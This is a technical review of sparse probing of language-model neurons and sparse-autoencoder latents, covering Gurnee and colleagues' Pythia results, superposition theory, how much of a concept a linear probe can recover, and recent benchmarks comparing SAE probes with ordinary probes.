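A sparse probe can still construct a concept. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues describe a model that represents "red" and "triangle" separately, so that a linear probe on the sum appears to find a feature for "red triangle". If "red" and "triangle" each have their own neuron, a 2-sparse probe can detect red triangles by thresholding the sum of the two neurons' activations, just as a linear probe can combine markers of plurality and proper names.

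Such a probe would be highly selective, and its score would not show that the model never combined the two concepts. A probe limited to k neurons can still combine those neurons unless k = 1.

At k = 1, the data can cause a similar error. If the negative examples include blue squares and blue triangles but no red squares, the neuron for "red" identifies red triangles perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a more realistic case, a probe for politicians. The table gives invented activations for a model that has one neuron for people and another for politics, but none for politicians.

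| Text | "Person" neuron | "Political" neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A politician's name | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| An athlete's name | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "The Democratic Party" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "table" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all the negative examples are names of other people, the "political" neuron scores perfectly. If they are random words such as "table", either neuron does. When the data contain all four kinds of text in equal numbers, each neuron has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.67. Better negative examples expose the false match at k = 1, but a 2-sparse probe can still add the two neurons and score perfectly.

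Random negative examples can also hide what a neuron responds to because they rarely include the cases most similar to the positive examples. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings.

For example, suppose a collection of papers contains 1,000 title tokens and 200,000 other tokens, 1% of which are in section headings, and the neuron responds to both titles and headings. If the experimenter samples 1,000 of the other tokens as negative examples, about ten will be from headings, and the neuron's precision will be 99%. In the full collection, the neuron responds to 2,000 heading tokens as well as the 1,000 title tokens, so its precision is 33%.

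### Testing a sparse probe

The test labels must not influence the choice of neurons. If an experimenter ranks neurons on all the data and splits off a test set afterwards, the lucky neuron from the random-label example keeps much of its advantage. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and *Beyond SAEs*, both from October 2026, choose neurons by mean difference on the training data alone.

The same applies to the choice of layer. With random labels and 1,000 test examples, the best of 16 independent layers would reach about 53% accuracy by luck. Gurnee and colleagues chose the best layer by its held-out score. The resulting inflation is negligible when F1 is above 0.8, but it could matter for a feature that the probe barely detects. Choosing the layer and k on a separate validation set would avoid this bias.

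Shuffling the labels measures how much a search can achieve by luck. The experimenter repeatedly permutes the labels and reruns the whole procedure, including the choice of neurons. Fan, Shao and Zhou suggest a similar standard for regression: a fit is hardly impressive unless it exceeds the 90th or 95th percentile of what the best unrelated variables would give. Where words or names recur, the experimenter should shuffle labels between words rather than tokens, as in a control task. Like control tasks, shuffling does not detect when a probe has constructed the concept itself.

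Hard negative examples, which share some but not all of the concept's properties, address the confounds in the data. For each compound word, Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 passages that ended with it and 8,000 that ended with only one of its two words in the right place. For "social security", a passage might end in "social media" or "national security". A neuron that responds to only one of the words is then a poor classifier, although a 2-sparse probe could still combine one neuron for each word. One can check for this by testing whether each chosen neuron responds to one of the words in other phrases.

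Precision and recall can suggest which negative examples are missing. High recall with low precision may mean that the neuron represents something broader than the label, while high precision with low recall may mean that it represents something narrower. To remove one confound when probing for facts about people, Gurnee and colleagues used only the surname tokens, because first names correlate with properties such as gender.

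A score at a single k doesn't show how much capacity the probe has or whether combining neurons suddenly improves the score. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* therefore reports results at k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Gurnee and colleagues also compare their results across k with those of probes on k random mixtures of all the neurons, to show how much of the score at each k depends on selecting particular neurons.

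Their attempt to find a neuron for falsehood shows why it matters to measure accuracy across the full range of k. On a set of true and false statements, probes on a few neurons did badly, and accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% at about k = 1,024. They suspect that the probe detected some sign of confusion at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself. In a layer of 8,192 neurons, a probe with k = 1,024 has a VC dimension of at least 4,096, so comparing its score with a score on shuffled labels would matter far more than it would at k = 1.

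## What the number of neurons says about superposition and polysemantic neurons

A probe may need many neurons because it adds up weak clues, as Gurnee and colleagues suspected when they probed for falsehood, or because the model spreads a single feature over many neurons. Superposition is the best-known reason to expect this spreading, but there are others, and the number of neurons alone is not enough to tell which reason applies.

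### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it. In the notation of *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each entry of x is the strength of one feature, or zero if the feature is absent. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in h. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ as close as possible to x, and errors on important features count for more.

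With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were present. When they were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

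Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature that is present also raises the scores of its two neighbours, an effect called interference. The ReLU and a negative b can filter it out as long as only one feature is present at a time. Gurnee and colleagues derive the required values. For five features, these are a squared length of 1.447 for each direction and −0.447 for every entry of b. A feature that is present then scores 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and each of its neighbours scores 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. The table shows what the same network returns when two features are present.

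| Features present | x′₁ | x′₂ | x′₃ | x′₄ | x′₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With features 1 and 3 present, both vanish from the output, and feature 2 appears although it is absent.

Superposition therefore works best for rare features. Suppose each feature occurs with probability p, independently of the others. The benefit of storing a feature is proportional to p, but two given features occur together with probability p². Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes such collisions a minor problem when p is small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also considers rare features natural candidates for superposition, and suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions.

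Real networks have more than two dimensions. At most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Still, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their toy-model findings carry over to real networks.

### Three neurons for "social security"

In an MLP layer, superposition means that several features share each neuron. A probe can still pick out one feature if the neurons that respond to it have little else in common. For example, in the invented activations below, each of the three neurons responds to "social security" and, more strongly, to two unrelated phrases.

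| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| blood pressure | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| side effects | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| high school | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| credit card | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| living room | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If all seven phrases are equally common, a 1-sparse probe on any of these neurons finds every "social security", but two thirds of its "yes" answers are wrong, so its F1 is 0.5. A second neuron doesn't help. On neurons A and B, "social security" lies at (1, 1), halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so no straight line can separate it from the phrases at both of those points. With all three neurons, a threshold of 2.5 on the sum classifies every phrase correctly.

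This works only if the other phrases never occur together. "Prime factors" and "side effects" at the same position would give a sum of 4, well above the threshold. This can't happen at a single token, because a token can complete only one two-word phrase. But if the experimenter sums or averages activations over a whole passage, as Gurnee and colleagues did for languages, the same three neurons could fail on a passage that contains several of the other phrases.

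Gurnee and colleagues found this arrangement in Pythia. For their 21 compound words, many individual neurons were almost perfect classifiers on the probe's own data, where each negative example shared one word with the target. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in an early layer of the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

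That neuron's strongest activations would not have revealed this. Over ten billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 fell on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at those might have concluded that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling.

Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that fire for the phrase "social security" but mostly not for either word alone. Each also fires for other inputs, some of which activate it more strongly than "social security" does. But the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. They believe this is the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

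Strictly, superposition requires more features than neurons, and nobody has counted the features. Gurnee and colleagues instead give a plausibility argument for it. GPT-3, for example, can probably recognise more people than it has neurons (about five million), and most names take several tokens, so recognising them requires some nonlinear step. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns the model as a whole and does not show that any particular layer has more features than neurons.

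Gurnee and colleagues also looked for traces of superposition in the weights. In their construction for storing n features around a circle, as n grows, the directions get longer (their squared length is 1.4 for five features and 20 for twenty) and the constant b gets more negative. In Pythia, the neurons with both large input weights and large negative constants are mostly in early layers, and they infer that the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest. This inference is indirect, because the construction gives every feature its own output neuron, whereas the claim is about features that share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that something else could explain the pattern in the weights.

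### Neurons for French and for Go

Gurnee and colleagues expected features of a whole passage, such as the language it is written in, to have their own neurons. These features seem important enough to justify one each. They are also harder to store in superposition than phrases are, because they may occur together and because detecting them often requires combining many small pieces of evidence, which leaves no sharp line between present and absent.

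The probes found such neurons for natural languages, programming languages and sources of text such as US patents. Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the neurons' activations on every token, because averages over a passage cannot distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns. In Pythia 1B, one neuron responds to the word "return" only in Go code, although many other languages use that keyword.

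They then fixed single neurons at zero and measured the model's loss, which is higher when it predicts the next token poorly. Zeroing the smallest model's French neuron raised its loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed its loss on other languages. Unlike a probe score, this is evidence that the model uses the neuron. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, zeroing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. That model has over 40 times as many neurons, so others may well do similar work.

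In the same kind of test on facts about people, Gurnee and colleagues removed neurons that identify a person's gender, a person's occupation or whether a person is alive, but the model's answers to questions about these facts hardly changed. They suggest that an earlier layer may already have computed the fact, or that other neurons may also provide it.

It remains unclear whether the French neuron is monosemantic. It also fires for French names in English text, and many of the neurons for programming languages stop firing inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues regard these exceptions as consistent with the neurons' main role, but they stress that a random sample of text would probably miss any very rare feature that the neuron also represents.

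A high score at k = 1 does not rule out superposition either. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The model represents 200 features in 100 dimensions and can distinguish each neuron's two features by whether the input is code or a romance novel. If the data contain only code, a 1-sparse probe can identify each code feature perfectly.

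### More neurons, or finer ones, in larger models

To see how the number of neurons a probe needs changes with model size, Gurnee and colleagues reduced k from 256 to 1 in all seven models and compared the best layer of each. Probes for programming languages and facts about people needed fewer neurons in larger models. Probes for parts of speech and compound words needed about as many at every size. Some of the simplest properties of the text were concentrated in fewer neurons in the smallest models than in larger ones.

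They explain this by two opposing effects of model size. Larger models learn rarer features, so a fact about people may have its own neuron only in models above a certain size. But larger models can also split a feature. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and capitals used for emphasis online. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the large model, though each may be monosemantic.

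Part of the improvement at k = 1 may also come from having more neurons to choose from. The smallest model has six layers of 2,048 neurons, and the largest has 32 layers of 16,384. Even if single neurons in larger models matched concepts no more closely on average, the best neuron in the best layer would probably match somewhat better.

### Four reasons why one neuron is not enough

Superposition would explain a probe that does badly with one neuron and well with three, but so would three other arrangements. The table gives an example of each and the observation that points to it.

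| Arrangement | Example | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | "social security" | The neurons fire together for the concept and separately for unrelated things |
| Union of finer features | athlete, with one neuron per sport | Each positive example activates only one of the neurons |
| Intersection of broader features | living female soccer player | The neurons fire together for the concept, and each also fires for one part of its definition |
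| Rotated basis | tense mixed with sentence type | Random directions predict the concept as well as neurons do |

A union is the easiest to recognise. If a model has one neuron for each of three equally common sports, a probe on one of them has no false positives but misses two thirds of the athletes. In the invented "social security" example, the probe missed nothing but had many false positives. The real compound-word neurons also had higher recall than precision. Gurnee and colleagues recommend checking which neurons are active at the same time, since an athlete normally activates the neuron for only one sport. They found such neurons for several kinds of athlete, though most responded to any word about the sport, and the "hockey" neuron seemed to be about Canada.

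Joint activity does not distinguish superposition from an intersection of properties. A living female soccer player activates the neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer" together, just as "social security" activates all three of its neurons. Precision and recall also look alike in the two cases. If the data contain all eight combinations of the three soccer-player properties equally often, each neuron has 100% recall but only 25% precision for living female soccer players.

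An experimenter can tell the difference by recording each neuron on a wide range of text and checking whether its other triggers share one of the concept's properties, such as being a living person, or are unrelated to the concept. Deciding what counts as related takes judgement. Gurnee and colleagues contrast a neuron for knives, forks and spoons with one for dice and poetry, and concede that the line between such cases is still subjective. Even if the concept were clearly the intersection of the neurons' three properties, this would not show that the model combines them, because the probe may be the only thing that adds them up, as with the red triangles.

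To test for a rotated basis, Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons with random directions. For the compound words, they multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate was a random weighted sum of all the neurons. They trained 1-sparse probes on the 100 most promising coordinates, kept the best 50, and averaged the results over five random matrices. Probes on real neurons scored higher. If the features did not tend to align with neurons, the scores should have been about the same.

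This is consistent with MLPs having a privileged basis, which encourages features to align with neurons, although features in superposition cannot all do so. Word vectors have no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying them by any invertible matrix M, and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹, doesn't change what the network computes.

The comparison shows that the neurons matter, but not how many of them a feature uses. For a typical compound word, between one and five neurons stood out, but all of the top 50 still had high scores. Gurnee and colleagues also plotted the probe's loss against k. The loss fell steadily and then stopped falling, which they think may mark the true number of neurons. That number probably depends on the data. Their negative examples all shared a word with the target, so the probe seldom had to separate the target from the unrelated phrases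 that also activate these neurons, which may take more neurons.

A single neuron may also fail because the label does not match any category in the model. In Pythia 6.9B, the best neuron for passive verbs fires for all of them, but also for neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Another neuron fires for most verbs but not passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and adding neurons may improve the probe's score by correcting the mismatch.

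Probes needed about 1,024 neurons to tell true statements from false ones, and no evidence clearly supports any of these explanations for that result. It could come from a feature spread over a thousand neurons or from a thousand weak signs of surprise. Gurnee and colleagues also found no small set of neurons for particular prefixes and suffixes, although dense probes did fairly well. Their explanation for this is that a token's vector already contains its spelling when it enters the network, so no MLP neuron needs to detect it.

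### What the counts on BERT's hidden states mean

The studies of BERT before 2023 counted coordinates of hidden states, which have no privileged basis. Gurnee and colleagues expect such coordinates to respond to several features even without superposition, so a large count in a hidden state is not evidence of superposition.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives a related theoretical reason for caution. It argues that a network trained for classification recovers the features underlying its data only up to a linear transformation. This result assumes, among other things, that different combinations of features always lead to different representations. When it holds, training determines which features the representation contains but does not assign them to particular coordinates.

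An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a property with two equally common values occupies one direction in a hidden state of 768 coordinates. The averages for the two values are eight standard deviations apart along that direction, and the noise is equally strong in all directions. If the direction is random relative to the axes, a probe on the best coordinates has roughly the following accuracy.

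| Coordinates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 35 | 98% |
| 768 | over 99.9% |

The curve has nearly flattened by 35 coordinates, the number that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found sufficient in BERT. A property that takes up a single dimension would look just as dispersed in arbitrary axes as they described BERT's encoding to be. The match in numbers is partly a coincidence, because real noise differs between directions, but the example shows that a count of 35 is compatible with a one-dimensional encoding. Their comparison with fastText has the same weakness, since the coordinates of word vectors have no special role either.

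Comparisons between properties in a single model are safer, because all the properties are measured on the same axes. Durrani and colleagues needed 400 coordinates of BERT for parts of speech and 1,500 for CCG supertags, and that gap probably reflects a real difference between the tasks, whatever the axes. Researchers could also test whether the axes matter by comparing hidden-state coordinates with random directions, as Gurnee and colleagues did for MLP neurons. Where neurons do no better than random directions, a probe's rank is more meaningful than its sparsity.

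### What a linear probe can recover from superposition

Even a dense linear probe may miss a feature that the model represents. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linearly represented features from linearly accessible ones. A feature is linearly represented if its presence adds a fixed direction to the activation. It is linearly accessible if some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers it. Under superposition, the weighted sum also picks up interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps, so a feature may be represented without being accessible.

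How much interference a probe can tolerate depends on s, the number of features active at once. This number is a property of the input and does not depend on k, the number of neurons the probe reads.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, study features that are either present or absent. One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions. Each feature's direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two directions is either 1/7 or −1/7, which is the most even spread possible. To read a feature, one takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and compares it with a threshold, as a linear probe does.

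With three active features, an absent feature scores at most 3/7, when all three overlaps are positive. A present feature scores at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, when its overlaps with the other two are negative. Any threshold between 3/7 and 5/7 therefore works for every set of three. With four active features, an absent feature can score as high as 4/7 and a present one as low as 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so no threshold works for every set of four. These worst cases are unusual, though, because positive and negative overlaps tend to cancel. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show a set of six active features for which a threshold of 6/7 still separates present from absent features.

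They prove that this gap between the worst case and the typical case is general. If n features have directions spread as evenly as in the example and n is much larger than the number of dimensions d, thresholding works for every set of up to about ½√d features. For random directions, the limit is also about √d, up to a logarithmic factor. In the typical case, where each feature is present independently with the same small probability, thresholding finds exactly the right set with high probability as long as the average number of active features is well below d/log n and the directions overlap little and cover the space evenly.

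Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, obtains a similar result for features with strengths between −1 and 1. The directions are random, the strengths do not depend on them, and the set of active features is fixed in advance. For m features in total, and leaving out the allowance for noise, every estimated strength is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

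d ≥ (2s/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The number of dimensions needs to grow only in proportion to s, the number of active features. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. If s overlaps all had the same sign, they would add up to s/√d, and keeping this sum small would take a number of dimensions proportional to s². With random signs, the overlaps partly cancel, and the sum is only about √(s/d). For 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.16 instead of 1.56, on a scale where the feature itself contributes 1.

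The constants matter in practice. With a million features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Vompa's formula gives about 3,800 dimensions for 25 active features and 15,300 for 100. A hidden state of 4,096 coordinates would satisfy the formula for 25 active features but not for 100. The formula is conservative, and it covers all million features at once. A researcher who probes for one feature can accept much more interference.

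A model's feature directions are also not random. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions. Their interference would then help a probe in ordinary text but could cause errors in a phrase like "Christmas in July".

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare linear probes with sparse inference, which looks for a small set of features whose directions add up to the observed activation y. It chooses the strengths z that minimise

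½‖y − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The second term is an L1 penalty on the features instead of the probe's weights. Because the method solves a new problem for each activation, its answer is not a fixed weighted sum of the coordinates. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that sparse inference needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. The larger number comes from a lower bound by Garg and colleagues that holds for the worst possible set of active features. Both numbers leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the requirements grow but not how many dimensions a real model needs.

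In simulations with known features, linear probes estimated feature strengths much less accurately as the number of features rose. At 10,000 features, their estimates had an average correlation below 0.1 with the true strengths, even though the probes had trained on those strengths. Sparse inference with the true directions stayed at 0.83 or higher. (Barin-Pacela and colleagues give 0.95 in their results and 0.83 in their conclusion.) Sparse inference also gave the right answer about 97% of the time when features appeared in combinations missing from the training data. Linear probes do worse on new combinations partly because they can use one feature to detect another. If feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 in training, a probe for feature 1 can rely partly on feature 2, and it fails when feature 1 occurs with feature 3 instead.

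Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so sparse inference has to learn them first. In the simulations, it learned them well enough to beat linear probes when there were up to about 500 features, but not when there were many more. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma 2 2B, sparse inference with learned directions averaged 95.8% accuracy and linear probes 95.6%. None of these tasks involved new combinations of features. On ordinary data, then, superposition seems to reduce a dense linear probe's accuracy very little.

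A k-sparse probe can lose far more. With 4,096 neurons, 100 other active features, and feature directions unrelated to the neuron axes, a dense probe for one more feature has interference of about 0.16. With a threshold of 0.5, it is right about 99.9% of the time. If the probe can read only eight neurons, even the best eight contain just 2% of the squared length of the feature's direction. The interference is then slightly larger than the signal, and accuracy drops to about 68% when the feature is present in half of the examples. Reaching 95% accuracy takes about 190 neurons.

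Real MLP neurons are not as bad as in this example, since Gurnee and colleagues found that they predict compound words better than random directions do. But in the example, a researcher who allowed the probe only eight neurons would probably conclude that the model barely represents the feature, even though the model represents it equally clearly whichever probe the researcher uses.

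## Sparse probes on learned features and the return to neurons, 2024–2026

Since 2023, many researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features that are spread over many neurons. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, which a k-sparse probe can take as inputs instead of neurons. By 2026, however, two groups had found that MLP neurons do about as well in some of the same tests.

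### Latents as inputs

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines an SAE by two equations, given here with h for the activation:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent, and an SAE usually has many more latents than h has coordinates. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most latents at zero, either through a penalty or by zeroing all but the largest few dozen. Researchers hope that each latent will then respond to a single feature of the model. To build a probe, the experimenter freezes the SAE, computes z for every labelled example, picks k latents and fits a logistic regression to them.

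Like PCA, an SAE never sees the labels, so it cannot fit its directions to them. But a probe on SAE latents has more directions to choose from. Some SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, a language model whose hidden state has 3,584 coordinates, have about a million latents. By Abramovich and Grinshtein's upper bound, the VC dimension of a k-sparse probe on a million latents is at most about 43 for k = 1, 560 for k = 16 and 3,700 for k = 128. A dense probe on the hidden state has a VC dimension of 3,585. Limiting a probe to one or 16 latents therefore makes it less flexible than the dense probe, but limiting it to 128 may not. Researchers who pick latents by a simple score use only part of this capacity.

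Limiting the number of latents also does less to stop a probe from building a concept than limiting the number of neurons. Every latent is a weighted sum of all the coordinates of h, passed through a nonlinearity. A single latent may therefore already add separate markers of plurality and proper names, which a 1-sparse probe on neurons cannot do. Latents can also let a linear probe compute functions that it could not compute from h directly. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are each 0 or 1, and two latents are ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and ReLU(h₂ − h₁). Their sum is 1 when exactly one of the two coordinates is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a 2-sparse probe on these latents computes "one or the other but not both". In this case the SAE has built part of the concept before the probe is trained on any labels. The SAE's success shows that the category helps to compress activations, which is some evidence that the model represents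 the category, but the model itself may never compute those latents.

### 113 data sets and four hard conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, expected latents to help most when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a probe has less to learn if a few latents already correspond to the right concepts. They collected 113 data sets of yes/no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. Their main experiments used the layer-20 hidden state of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They reproduced the core results in Llama-3.1-8B.

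They ranked latents by mean difference, as Gurnee and colleagues had ranked neurons, and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to the top 16 or 128. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the hidden state: L2-penalised logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and MLPs.

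For each data set, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. Choosing the best of many SAE probes by test score would have overstated their performance. They made this selection once with only the five baselines and once with SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

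They then tried four harder conditions. In two of them, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
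| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted inputs | Altered test texts for eight data sets | SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

The result for little data is the most surprising, since a probe with few inputs should overfit less. Part of the reason may be that some latents in a large dictionary separate the training examples by chance, as some neurons in a large layer do. With five positive and five negative examples, and 16,384 latents that are each on or off at random with equal probability, about 32 latents would separate the examples perfectly. Real latents are mostly off, so fewer would do so.

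The probes failed in a different way on the shifted data. One latent identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The 1-sparse probe had found a clean feature, but one narrower than the concept. When Kantamneni and colleagues also removed latents that another language model judged irrelevant, the AUC on two shifted data sets rose by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

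Probes that use only a few latents are at least easy to inspect. One latent distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that data set, AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human-written ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues could also discover this without an SAE, by checking where an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

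In one case, low capacity did seem to help. A panel of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels in CoLA, a data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. All the classifiers had similar overall accuracy against the panel's labels, but on the disputed sentences a single latent did best, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression. A probe on one latent has little capacity to fit wrong labels. But if it did better on the disputed sentences and no better overall, it must have done worse on the others.

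These results do not show that latents are the wrong features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Linear probes already do well on ordinary data, so there may be little room for improvement.

### Reading a whole text

Bricken and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that probes on SAE latents slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They took each latent's maximum over all tokens in a text, and for the baseline they did the same with each coordinate of the hidden state. The result of taking a maximum depends on the choice of axes. It makes sense for a latent that detects something anywhere in a text, but much less for an arbitrary coordinate.

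Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on 60 of their data sets. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. Letting only the SAE probes take maxima over the text raised this to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline a better way of reading several tokens, a probe with two learned vectors q and v:

score = Σₜ αₜ (hₜ·v), where αₜ = softmax(hₜ·q) over all tokens t

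The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v is used to detect the property. With this baseline included, the SAE probes won 8.7% of the time. More than half of their apparent advantage had come from comparing them with a baseline that used less of the text.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, nevertheless agree with Bricken and colleagues. They used activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents. They took each latent's maximum over the text, ranked the latents by mean difference and found that keeping about 1,000 worked well. They conclude that probes on these latents outperform probes on raw activations.

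A probe on 1,000 latents is sparse only relative to the size of the dictionary. The harassment test set, a fifth of the data, had 149 positive examples. If positives were equally common in the rest of the data, the balanced training set had about 1,200 examples, barely more than the number of latents. Restricting the probe to 1,000 latents therefore hardly limited what it could fit, and any further limit had to come from the penalty on its weights.

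The sparsity of the latents may not have mattered either. Tillman and Mossing also took maxima of the values W_enc h + b_enc, before the step that sets most of them to zero, and these worked equally well. This suggests that the benefit came from taking maxima along learned directions. At a single token, a weighted sum of these values is a linear probe on h, so the directions would add no capacity there.

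When the extra computation of running the model again is acceptable, Tillman and Mossing recommend instead adding a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and training an ordinary probe on the resulting activations. They found that this needs less training data and generalises well. The question presumably leads the model to work out more of the answer itself, leaving less for the probe to learn.

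### Sparse probing as a score for SAEs

Researchers also use k-sparse probes to judge SAEs by how well probes on their latents perform. High accuracy with few latents is meant to show that the latents match human concepts. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes such a score. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the score covers five data sets with properties such as language and profession, and SAEBench's designers later added a version based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues.

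Feature splitting and absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024, complicate this reading. In splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one, much as larger Pythia models seem to have separate neurons for different uses of capital letters. A probe limited to one latent (k = 1) then scores lower, even if each narrow latent is a good feature.

In absorption, a broad latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose one latent responds to words that begin with S and another to the word "short". Both should activate on "short", but training favours fewer active latents, so the SAE may add the S direction to the "short" latent and leave the S latent off. If such exceptions make up 20% of words that begin with S, a 1-sparse probe on the S latent has perfect precision but 80% recall, for an F1 of 0.89. A probe with more latents can include those that cover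 the exceptions, and the score recovers. A low score at k = 1 may thus reflect how the SAE divides a property that the model represents as a single direction, while a high score at k = 20 may hide the division. *SAEBench* has a separate test for absorption.

A high score is also hard to interpret without baselines. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the hidden states of ten models and probed most of them on four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. They averaged each latent over up to 64 tokens and selected latents by mutual information with the label. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent. Random guessing would average about 35% if all classes were equally common.

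| Model | 1 chosen latent | 20 chosen | 100 chosen | 20 random | First principal component | Whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 38.2 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 46.8 | 38.7 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 45.5 | 38.4 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 46.7 | 38.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 47.1 | 39.8 | 86.4 |

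Probes on 20 chosen latents scored within about five to seven points of probes on the whole hidden state, and 27 to 34 points above probes on 20 random latents. Selection seemed to matter much less for Fan and colleagues' probes on BERT neurons, though those probes used easier yes/no questions. One reason may be that a random latent is inactive for most texts, while a random neuron nearly always has a nonzero value.

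The first principal component is close to useless here, although it accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen. Delisle and Tan trace this component to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. An SAE must reconstruct this direction to get a low error, but many different sets of latents can do this. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 latents by how much zeroing each one raised the model's loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start.

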